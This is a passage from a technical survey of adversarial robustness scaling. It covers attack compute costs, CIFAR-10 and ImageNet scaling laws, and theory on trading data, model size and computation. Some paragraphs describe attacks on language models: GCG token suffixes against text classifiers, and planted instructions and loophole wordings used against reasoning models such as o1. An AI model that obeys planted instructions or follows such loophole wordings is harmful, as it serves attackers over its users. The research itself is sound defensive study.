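where $\tau$ is the attack radius for each patch and $a$ grows with the number of dimensions and the strength of the signal. If $a = 40$, an attack half as long as the signal raises the bound from $e^{-40}$ to $e^{-10}$, which is still only about 0.005%. Under weak attacks, the network learns to attend to the signal. Under stronger ones, attention stays almost uniform and the transformer behaves like a linear model, which needs a stronger signal or more examples.

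The theorem requires the number of dimensions to be much larger than the square of the number of examples. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, that square is 2.5 billion, while each image has only 3,072 dimensions. The theorem therefore does not contradict Rice and colleagues' experiments.

### Limits that apply to every method

The main argument against blaming training methods is that years of work on them have improved robust accuracy, but it remains below clean accuracy. This is weak evidence by itself, because a better method may still exist. Solving the training problem more exactly may not be enough, since even robust empirical risk minimization (RERM), which solves it exactly, can fail on some classes of classifiers.

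Lower bounds are a stronger objection because they hold for any training method, including those not yet invented. They include Schmidt and colleagues' bound on the amount of data needed, Bubeck and Sellke's bound on model size, and the attack-radius term in Hou and colleagues' formula. A better training method can at most reach these bounds.

However, each bound depends on its own assumptions about the data. None of them prevents a small network from being robust on Frei and colleagues' clusters, where the training method is clearly at fault. Photographs may have some features of both kinds of task. Training causes at least the part of the error on photographs that comes from robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, stopping training at the right time lowered robust error by 8.2 points with the same network and data and less computation, but the error was still 43.2%.

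## What experiments show about data, compute and model size

Early stopping lowered robust error on CIFAR-10 to about 43%. Newer networks have reduced it to about 25%. Most of them are larger, and they train for longer on millions of generated images. Experiments that vary model size, training time and data separately show which of them still limits robustness. Similar experiments on language models compare the computation that attackers and defenders need.

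### The cost of one training step

In ordinary training, each step runs the network forward on an image and then backward to work out how to change the parameters. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so a step costs as much as three forward passes. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, made the same count for a typical form of adversarial training, with ten attack steps and the TRADES loss:

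- The ten attack steps cost 20 forward passes. Each includes a backward pass, but this one only works out how to change the image, which halves its cost.
- One more forward pass gives the network's output on the clean image, which the attack uses for comparison.
- The parameter update costs six forward passes instead of three, because TRADES uses both the clean and the attacked image.

The total is 27 forward passes, nine times the compute of an ordinary step. By the same count, Mądry and colleagues' seven-step version takes 17, nearly six times the compute of an ordinary step.

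Faster variants make the attack cheaper. "Free" adversarial training uses each backward pass twice, to update both the perturbation and the parameters, so a step costs about as much as in ordinary training. YOPO ("You Only Propagate Once") runs most of its attack steps through the first layer alone. "Fast" adversarial training takes a single attack step from a random starting point, which costs five forward passes in all. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, gives their results on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks:

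| Method | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-step training | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| YOPO | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.2% | 44.8% |
| Free | WideResNet-34-10 | 86.1% | 41.5% |
| Fast | PreActResNet-18 (smaller) | 83.3% | 43.2% |

These variants save most of the extra computation and lose at most three points of robust accuracy. They may not work as well at current levels of robustness. No method that RobustBench labels as fast gets above 45%, but all date from 2019 and 2020, before generated training images became common.

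### A formula for robust accuracy

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's performance from the resources used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues derived such laws for adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255. They trained eight WideResNets, a standard family of image networks, with 6 million to 316 million parameters. The training sets contained 5 million to 100 million generated images, nearly all used only once. The images came from seven generator settings, whose quality was measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is 0 if generated images are statistically indistinguishable from real ones. The FID ranged from 35.5 for the worst setting to 1.65 for the best.

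For a network with $N$ parameters and $D$ training images of FID $F$, the fitted loss is

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}.$$

The formula's first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the number of images grows. The third depends only on image quality. The loss $L$ combines performance on clean and attacked images, and in runs with the best-quality images, accuracy under a 40-step attack was close to $1.26 - 0.75L$. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the formula to runs with four of the generator settings, and it also accurately predicted the losses for two others. It fit the setting with the worst images poorly, so Bartoldson and colleagues developed a more complex formula that covers all seven settings.

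For the largest network in the fit, with 100 million images of the best quality, the formula gives 71% accuracy under attack. It also shows how much each resource could add:

| Change | Gain in accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Twice as many parameters | 0.7 points |
| Twice as many images | 1.2 points |
| Unlimited parameters | 4.6 points |
| Unlimited images of the same quality | 8.2 points |
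| Perfect image quality, once both are unlimited | 6.1 points |

By this estimate, data limits accuracy more than model size does, but improving either alone is not enough. Even with all three improvements, accuracy stops at about 90%.

The formula also implies that network size and the number of images should grow at about the same rate. The previous best training method reached 70.7% under AutoAttack, but its network was too large for its computing budget. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 71.6% on the same budget with a network less than a third of the size. They then trained a 366-million-parameter network on 500 million images, some of them repeated, and set a record of 73.71%, with 93.68% clean accuracy.

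By their formula for training compute, that run took about $1.4 \times 10^{21}$ arithmetic operations, roughly 4,500 times as many as ordinary training of a 37-million-parameter WideResNet for 200 passes over CIFAR-10 would take. The attacks account for a factor of nine, the larger network for a factor of ten and the additional images for a factor of fifty. Scaling up in this way to the human level, which they put at about 90%, would take around $10^{30}$ operations, which they calculate would keep 25,000 modern processors busy for about 3,000 years.

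The predicted ceiling is much less certain than the prediction of slow progress. It is extrapolated from networks with little more than 70% accuracy under attack, and the more complex formula gives a lowest possible loss of 0.52, which corresponds to about 87% accuracy. Both formulas also assume WideResNets and the same training method.

### Attacked images that no longer show their label

Bartoldson and colleagues then tested whether the ceiling reflects a real limit. Under AutoAttack, their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, including images it got wrong without an attack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions of these images, and the three people also classified the originals. The three people's accuracy was on average 25% lower on the attacked versions. If people would correctly label every attacked image that the network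 got right, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling.

An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four classifiers labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, about 7% of the test set. Some of these had no recognisable object. In 39% of these, most people gave the same wrong answer as the network, because the attack had made the image look like another class. Without the invalid images, the network's accuracy under attack rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and estimated human accuracy to 96.46%.

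Part of the measured robust error therefore arises because, under the original-label definition, the old label remains the correct answer even when the perturbation has changed what the image shows. Gourdeau observed that small perturbations generally preserve the true label on CIFAR-10, which is true for most images at this radius but not all.

The study was small, and its participants were researchers on the project. They also misclassified more than a tenth of the unattacked originals, so the attack did not cause all of their errors. The attacks targeted the network rather than people, and attacking a different network would produce different invalid images. The close match between 90.46% and the predicted ceiling may therefore be partly a coincidence. The invalid images are better evidence than this match that a perfect score on this benchmark is impossible.

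### The best results in late 2026

Bartoldson and colleagues' model, with 73.71% robust accuracy, still led RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranked it first in June. A modified version of the model, called MeanSparse, had scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack reduced its accuracy to 73.10%.

*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a robust accuracy of 74.97% and a clean accuracy of 95.76%. This is the highest published robust accuracy that no stronger attack is known to have lowered. It is only 1.3 points above the 2024 record, which is consistent with the forecast of slow growth. The forecast ceiling is still about 15 points higher, so this result does not test it.

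Wu, Song and colleagues also measured the effect of generated images directly. They trained the same vision transformer for the same number of epochs with different mixtures of real and generated images. With CIFAR-10's own training images alone, accuracy was 77.2% on clean images and 56.9% under a 40-step attack. When generated images made up 90% of the mixture, these figures rose to 94.4% and 73.8%. Changes in scale had smaller effects on AutoAttack accuracy:

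| Network | Epochs | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 71.31% |
| ViT-L/2 (larger) | 2,000 | 72.17% |
| ViT-B/2 | 6,000 | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 10,000 | 74.97% |

A lack of varied images therefore limited this vision transformer far more than its size or training time did. The effect may be smaller for WideResNets, since vision transformers are known to need a lot of data.

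On ImageNet, where the usual radius is 4/255, the best robust accuracy is about 71%, with 83.9% clean accuracy. This result, from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), beat the previous record by 11.4 points, using a training procedure that needs less compute to make such a large run feasible. The model has about 1 billion parameters and was trained on about 5 billion examples, according to *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025). The highest AutoAttack score on RobustBench's ImageNet list is lower, at 62.12%. That model uses MeanSparse, so a stronger attack might reduce this figure too.

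Robust models are still less accurate on clean images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 models from RobustBench with ordinary ones and calculated the average loss of clean accuracy in percentage points:

| Dataset and attack | All robust models, against the same network with ordinary training | All robust models, against the best ordinary model | Ten most robust models, against the best ordinary model |
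|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 7.9 | 12.0 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 4.0 | 7.7 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 14.0 | 29.5 | 21.2 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 8.5 | 17.9 | 13.1 |

The first column covers only the models for which Bunzel found a published result for exactly the same network.

In every row, the ten most robust models lose less clean accuracy than the average robust model, which suggests that robustness does not always come at the expense of accuracy. However, the most robust models also tend to be larger and to use more data, which can improve both, so a trade-off could still exist between models trained with the same resources.

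### Language models as classifiers

In text, an attacker can add words instead of changing pixels. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) attacked language models that classify text, for example as spam or not spam. Their main attack, GCG, adds ten tokens (short pieces of text) to the end of the input and uses the model's gradients to improve them over many iterations. They tested Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and some models from the newer Qwen2.5 family.

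Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million.

Adversarial training improved robustness at every model size. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 new examples and trained the model on 1,000 clean and attacked examples. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or improved, so the accuracy loss seen with images is not universal. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness but more total computation, because they use more to process each example.

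Howe and colleagues then compared the computation used by attackers and defenders. At every model size, the attack succeeded more often when both sides doubled their computation. For example, if the attack computation needed for a 2% success rate grows as the defender's computation to the power 0.7, a defender who uses ten times as much computation forces the attacker to use only about five times as much. Attacking larger models took more computation relative to defending them, so Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage, though this had not happened for any model in the study.

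The defence's effectiveness also depended on where the attacker added the text. After training against attacks that added text to the end of the input, large models resisted most attacks that inserted it 90% of the way through, while small models improved less. No model reliably resisted text added at the beginning.

### How the cost of defence grows with model size

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) uses Howe and colleagues' public data to estimate how quickly the computation needed for defence grows. Canale registered the analysis before looking at the outcomes, so the results could not influence the choice of method. The main analysis covers spam classifiers of eight sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. It measures the computation spent on adversarial training, including the search for attacks, until the attack's success rate falls to 10% or less and stays there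 at the next check.

The computation needed for defence grew as model size to the power 0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78. The largest model is about 340 times the size of the smallest, so its defence took about 33 times as much computation. Larger models therefore take more computation to defend, as Howe and colleagues found. But pretraining computation grows in proportion to size for these models, so defence fell from about 0.3% of pretraining computation for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

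The main weakness is that the training recipe changed with model size. The smallest model trained for up to 60 rounds and the largest for five. Over those rounds, the attacks used in training strengthened from 8 to 64 iterations. Small models therefore spent longer on weak attacks, which probably inflated the training compute they needed and made the exponent too low. The four smallest models shared a recipe, but their estimate of 0.25 has an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to settle the question.

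The main analysis uses only two training runs per model size and one type of attack at a fixed strength. Three other tasks gave exponents between 0.35 and 0.49. No model trained only against random added tokens reached the 10% target against GCG, so the exponent applies to a particular training method. Canale does not extend the result to AI assistants or to larger models.

### Spending more computation on each answer

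A model can also use extra computation after training. Randomized smoothing does this by classifying many noisy copies of an image. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, can reason for longer.

Zaremba and colleagues tested whether longer reasoning makes attacks less successful, using two OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without any adversarial training for the tasks. It generally did, and it often reduced the attacks' success rate to nearly zero when the rules were clear, as in an arithmetic problem with a planted instruction to give a different answer. The benefit was much less consistent when it was debatable whether a request broke the rules, because attackers could find wordings that the rules did not clearly cover. Longer reasoning also helped a version of o1 that accepts images, but the altered images had been designed to fool another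 model, which is a weaker test than using images designed to fool o1 itself.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that extra computation also made smaller open models more robust. But when attackers could access the intermediate reasoning, longer reasoning made the models less robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra computation helps most in models that are already fairly robust, for example after adversarial training. Its experiments included image attacks that used full knowledge of the model. The benefit of extra reasoning therefore depends on the model's training and on what the attacker can see.

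### Comparing the theories with the measurements

The image experiments, like Schmidt and colleagues' tests with smaller training sets, support the view that more data improves robustness. But robustness improves much more slowly than in their Gaussian model, where a few extra examples remove most of the robust error. On CIFAR-10, doubling the number of images removes only about 15% of the part of the loss that depends on data. Zhang, Peng and Yang's bound is closer in form to the CIFAR-10 results, with one term that falls as a power of the number of examples and another that depends only on the attack radius. Bartoldson and colleagues used a single radius, so their runs do not test whether the constant part of the loss depends on it in the same way.

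Larger networks also did better, as Nakkiran's explanation predicts and as Mądry and colleagues had found on handwritten digits. The law of robustness is harder to test. It applies to models that fit noise in their training labels, but Bartoldson and colleagues' networks were trained on most images only once, which left little chance of memorizing them. The ImageNet record came from increasing both model size and data, so it does not show whether earlier networks were too small.

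The results put some limits on the computational explanation. In the cryptographic tasks, an efficient learner can do no better than guess once the attacker has removed the easy feature. Guessing gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the best network classifies 75% of attacked images correctly, so most of these images are not hard in that sense, though the rest could be. The estimate of $10^{30}$ operations does not settle whether they are, because it applies only to current training methods and a different algorithm might need far fewer.

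Using the same resources better has also improved robustness, which gives some support to the view that training methods are at fault. Bartoldson and colleagues gained about one point by choosing a better network size for the same amount of compute. This is small next to the 17 points that Wu, Song and colleagues gained from generated images, but it came from adjusting an existing method and does not limit what a new one could achieve.

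## Whether data, computation and model size can substitute for one another

On CIFAR-10, robustness improved with more data, longer training and larger networks, but constructed tasks show that these resources cannot always substitute for one another. The data requirement that Schmidt and colleagues proved for their Gaussian model holds for every training algorithm and every family of models, so neither computation nor model size can replace missing examples. In Degwekar and colleagues' pseudorandom-function task, a compact robust classifier exists and a few examples contain enough information to identify it, but no efficient learner can find it. In less extreme cases, one resource can partly replace another.

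### Model size and data

The formula that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted to their CIFAR-10 experiments gives a rough estimate of how far model size and data can substitute for each other. Their largest fitted network was trained on 100 million images. With half as many images, it would need about 4.6 times as many parameters to reach the same loss. With a quarter as many, it would need about 100 times as many parameters, which is far outside the range they tested. With an eighth, no network would be large enough. A network half the size would need about 60% more images to reach that loss.

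No theorem explains how data, computation and model size substitute for one another. The law of robustness shows that a model with too few parameters must have a large Lipschitz constant if it fits noisy labels, but Bubeck and Sellke left open how this relates to robust error on new inputs. More and colleagues studied the question using Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels. To calculate it, one gives each training example a random label of $+1$ or $-1$, finds the function whose outputs correlate best with those labels, and averages this correlation over all possible labellings. If the complexity is low, no function in the class can do much better on the training data than on new data.

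Their argument uses squared loss. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the label noise, $L$ the function's Lipschitz constant and $\rho$ the attack radius:

1. An attack changes the function's output by at most $L\rho$. If the ordinary training loss is $\sigma^2 - \epsilon$, the robust training loss is therefore at most $(\sqrt{\sigma^2-\epsilon} + L\rho)^2$.
2. No function can predict the noise, so the robust loss on new data is at least $\sigma^2$. With $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, a training loss of 0.16 and $L\rho = 0.05$, the robust loss is at most 0.2025 on the training data and at least 0.25 on new data.
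3. A gap of this size requires a Rademacher complexity of at least about half the gap. In $d$ dimensions, the complexity of functions with Lipschitz constant $L$ is at most of order $(1+L)\,n^{-1/d}$ for $n$ examples. Comparing the two gives a lower bound on $L$.

For the whole class, the bound is of order $n^{1/d}$, as Wu and colleagues had already found. For the subset of functions with small robust loss, the bound also depends on the attack radius. In the example, this second bound never exceeds $0.1/\rho$, however large $n$ is.

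The argument does not show that having too few parameters leads to high robust error on new data. It never uses the number of parameters, which More and colleagues note would enter only with an extra assumption such as isoperimetry. The guaranteed gap is also largest for the most stable functions, because their robust training loss is lowest, so it shows that a function has fitted noise, not that the function is fragile. The bound for the subset also needs a huge amount of data. Even if its unknown constant were 1, the bound would be uninformative in ten dimensions until $n$ reached about $3 \times 10^{13}$ in this example.

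Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, measured an exchange between size and data directly, though in a very different setting. They studied in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. In their synthetic version, each task is a linear rule for predicting a number, and the model is a one-layer transformer with a simplified attention mechanism. The attacker does not alter individual inputs but shifts the distribution of tasks by a distance of up to $\rho$. For five model capacities $m$ (the dimension of each attention head), they measured how many extra examples the prompt needed to keep the error at a fixed target. The number grew roughly in proportion to $\rho^2$:

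| Capacity $m$ | Extra examples per unit of $\rho^2$ |
|---|---|
| 16 | 1,195 |
| 32 | 972 |
| 64 | 832 |
| 128 | 737 |
| 256 | 675 |

Raising $\rho$ from 0.5 to 1 takes about 900 more examples at the smallest capacity and about 500 more at the largest. Each doubling of capacity saves about a third fewer examples than the one before. If that continued, the coefficient would level off at around 550, so capacity could replace only about half of the extra examples.

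The paper's theory does not explain the falling coefficients. It bounds the worst-case error by the ordinary error plus terms proportional to $\rho\sqrt{d/m}$ and $\rho^2/\sqrt N$, where $d$ is the input dimension and $N$ the number of examples. In this bound, extra examples cannot reduce the first term and extra capacity cannot reduce the second. An upper bound also cannot prove that the extra examples are necessary, so the evidence that examples and capacity can be exchanged comes from the synthetic experiment.

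Zhang, Zhang and Liu also tested 21 pretrained language models by flipping the labels of some examples in the prompt. In one family, a model with 0.5 billion parameters stayed above 70% accuracy with up to 44% of the labels flipped, and one with 3 billion did so with up to 59% flipped. But a model that is still accurate when most of its examples are wrong is probably relying on what it learned in pretraining, so this test provides little evidence about learning from examples under attack.

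### Model size and computation

A small robust network can be hard to find even if it exists. Yu and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a ReLU network with one hidden layer of two neurons can robustly memorize a given dataset at a given $\ell_\infty$ radius. They did this by showing that the problem is equivalent to a version of satisfiability with six variables per clause. Unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm can find such a network whenever one exists.

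If the network can be larger, no search is needed. Yu and colleagues' construction, which uses about 12 parameters for each dimension of each example, takes its weights directly from the data and can be computed in polynomial time. For CIFAR-10, most of the computation is comparing 1.25 billion pairs of training images to find the smallest distance between classes. This takes about 4 trillion subtractions, which a modern graphics processor can do in seconds.

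For two classes, Yu and colleagues avoid the enormous weights that this network needs at large radii with a second construction, which has more parameters by a factor of about $\log n$ for inputs of dimension $n$. It finds the nearest training example and outputs

$$y \cdot \max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{2r}{\lambda}\right),$$

where $y$ is that example's label, $r$ is the distance to it, and $\lambda$ is the smallest distance between examples with different labels. The Lipschitz constant is $2/\lambda$. No function that fits the labels can have a lower one, because its output has to change from $+1$ to $-1$ over a distance of $\lambda$.

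This does not solve the practical problem, because the formula gives zero for every input farther than $\lambda/2$ from all the training examples. The network therefore cannot classify a new photograph unless it closely resembles an old one. Yu and colleagues did not study generalization. Their hardness result covers only a tiny architecture, and they leave open whether it extends to general ones. Fitting data with no robustness requirement is also NP-hard for some very small networks, including a single ReLU, so the difficulty may have more to do with the size of the network than with robustness.

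Greater width also helps adversarial training succeed on the training set. *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2019) proved that a sufficiently wide network reaches a loss, under the attack used in training, close to the optimal robust loss. In *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020) note that this analysis needs width and running time exponential in the input dimension. Under assumptions they call natural, they proved that polynomial width and running time are enough for ReLU networks to reach a low robust training loss.

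For new inputs, the extra size may require too much computation. Li and colleagues' grid can require exponentially many parameters, which would take exponential time just to write down. In the pseudorandom-function task, a small network would be enough, but a larger one is no easier to train, because every efficient algorithm fails at this task, including any that trains a polynomial-size network in polynomial time.

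### Data and computation

Extra examples can make a hard learning problem easy. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) proved this for ordinary learning in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, with a class of rules based on logical formulas. Each rule has its own secret formula. An input consists of a formula and a position $i$. If the formula is the secret one, the label is the $i$th bit of a solution that has been encoded with an error-correcting code. Otherwise, the label is 0.

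Suppose the secret formula has 300 variables and the encoded solution has 600 bits. A single example with label 1 reveals the formula. A learner with unlimited time can then solve it and work out the whole rule, but trying every assignment would take about $10^{90}$ attempts. A learner that sees 3,000 examples with this formula at random positions will, on average, have seen more than 99% of the 600 positions, so it can store their labels and look them up instead of solving the formula.

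To prove that a fast learner really needs many examples, Blanc and colleagues turned such a learner into an algorithm for solving formulas. If 20 examples were enough, one could solve a formula as follows:

1. Make up 20 inputs that contain the formula, at random positions.
2. Try all $2^{20}$ (about a million) ways to label them, and run the learner on each.
3. One labelling matches a real solution. From that labelling, the learner will probably produce a nearly correct copy of the encoded solution, which the code can repair. Checking the repaired solution is easy.

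With $m$ examples, this takes about $2^m$ times as long as running the learner once. If $m$ is proportional to $\log n$ for a formula with $n$ variables, that factor is polynomial in $n$, so a polynomial-time learner that needed so few examples would imply that RP equals NP. A fast learner can succeed with a number of examples proportional to $n$, while a learner with unlimited time needs only a constant number.

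Blanc and colleagues also gave a sharper version, in which learning takes exponential time even with $\delta n$ examples for some constant $\delta > 0$. It assumes that randomized algorithms need exponential time for 3-SAT. OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Aaronson (2026) mentions in *Podcast about the Topic*, also refutes this assumption, because every deterministic algorithm is also a randomized one. The version based on RP and NP is unaffected. A randomized form of the weaker hypothesis that Brunner and colleagues revived would restore almost the same trade-off, with roughly $n^{0.99}$ examples instead of $\delta n$.

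This theorem doesn't involve an attacker, but a technique that Degwekar and colleagues used for other tasks extends it to robust learning. The technique encodes each input with an error-correcting code and adds the label as an unprotected bit. If an attacker can overwrite that bit, a robust learner needs either many examples or a great deal of computation, as in the original theorem. Extra data can therefore make robust learning tractable on some tasks, although this task is as artificial as those built from cryptography.

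Most known results about robust learning show a computational requirement that more data cannot remove. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* gives a minimum number of RERM calls, and Bubeck and colleagues show that their hidden-directions task requires exponentially many statistical queries.

*Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning* (2020) gives another example. Its learner can call only an ordinary training procedure. The number of examples the learner needs does not depend on how many perturbations the attacker can choose from, but the number of calls has to grow with the logarithm of that number. For CIFAR-10 images at radius 8/255, the natural logarithm is about 8,700. Thousands of calls might be feasible, but the algorithm also has to list every perturbation explicitly, and there are too many to list. The paper suggests sampling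 perturbations instead, favouring those that many of the classifiers trained so far get wrong, but this would require an efficient way to find them.

### Voting as a substitute for a larger model

Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest that their voting method may work as a form of overparameterization that combines many models instead of enlarging one. They relate this to the law of robustness.

A vote over 1,000 networks with a million parameters each is a network with about a billion parameters, but the extra size does not explain why voting works. In Montasser and colleagues' class with private weak spots, a vote over any three different classifiers is perfectly robust. The class of all three-way votes also contains every original classifier, as a vote over three copies of itself. RERM on this larger class could therefore still return one of the fragile originals, because it fits the training data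 just as well. Hanneke and Shaeiri's proof depends on how the members of the vote are trained, because it uses the fact that many of them were not trained on a given example.

They also cite *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024), which studies averaging over random features models with more parameters than they need to fit the data. An infinite ensemble of these models makes the same predictions as a single infinitely wide one, and finite ensembles quickly approach a single model with the same total number of parameters. The equivalence is exact if training does not penalize large weights, and approximate if the penalty is small.

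This result supports comparing ensembles to larger models, but gives no reason to expect either to be robust. Bombari and colleagues proved that random features models fitted to noisy labels are fragile at every width. If averaging many of them gives nearly the same function as one wider model, the average should be fragile too. The RERM classifiers in Hanneke and Shaeiri's theorem also differ from random features models because they fit whole perturbation sets. Hanneke and Shaeiri acknowledge that no formal equivalence follows, so their reading of voting as added capacity is an analogy. One could test the analogy on images by comparing a vote over several adversarially trained networks with a single network that has the same total number of parameters.

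### Which resource is costly in each result

The results differ on which resource robustness requires in large amounts, largely because they rest on different assumptions about the data, the learner and what counts as success. In the table, $d$ is the input dimension unless otherwise stated, and $N$ is the number of training examples.

| Result | Cheap | Costly | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and colleagues | Computation and size (a linear classifier is enough) | Data, growing roughly like $\sqrt d$ | Two Gaussian classes with unknown centres |
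| Hanneke and Shaeiri | Data, at the same rate as ordinary learning | Computation, for many RERM calls | Finite VC dimension and exact RERM |
| *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* | Data | Computation, with at least as many RERM calls as the dual VC dimension | Worst-case classes that the learner can access only through RERM |
| Bubeck and colleagues | Data, about $d$ examples | Computation, exponential in a power of $d$ | Statistical query algorithms |
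| Degwekar and colleagues, pseudorandom functions | Data and size | Computation | One-way functions exist |
| Bubeck and Sellke | Not covered | Size, about $Nd$ parameters for a stable fit | Isoperimetry, noisy labels and weights of limited size |
| Kim and colleagues | Size, at very small robustness ratios | Size, at large ratios | Worst-case training sets, with no guarantee for new inputs |
| Li and colleagues | Size for fitting the training set, about $Nd$ parameters | Size for new inputs, exponential in $d$ | Separated classes with worst-case labels |
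| Yu and colleagues, two hidden neurons | Size | Computation | P ≠ NP |
| Yu and colleagues, large network | Computation | Size, about $Nd$ parameters | Success on the training set only |
| Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues | Computation, polynomial time | Size, very wide networks | Success on the training set only |
| Blanc and colleagues, few examples | Data, a constant number of examples | Computation | RP ≠ NP, for ordinary learning |
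| Blanc and colleagues, many examples | Computation | Data, proportional to the number of variables | None, for ordinary learning |
| Zhang, Zhang and Liu | Not covered | Data, though less so at higher capacity | Synthetic linear tasks and a shift in the task distribution |
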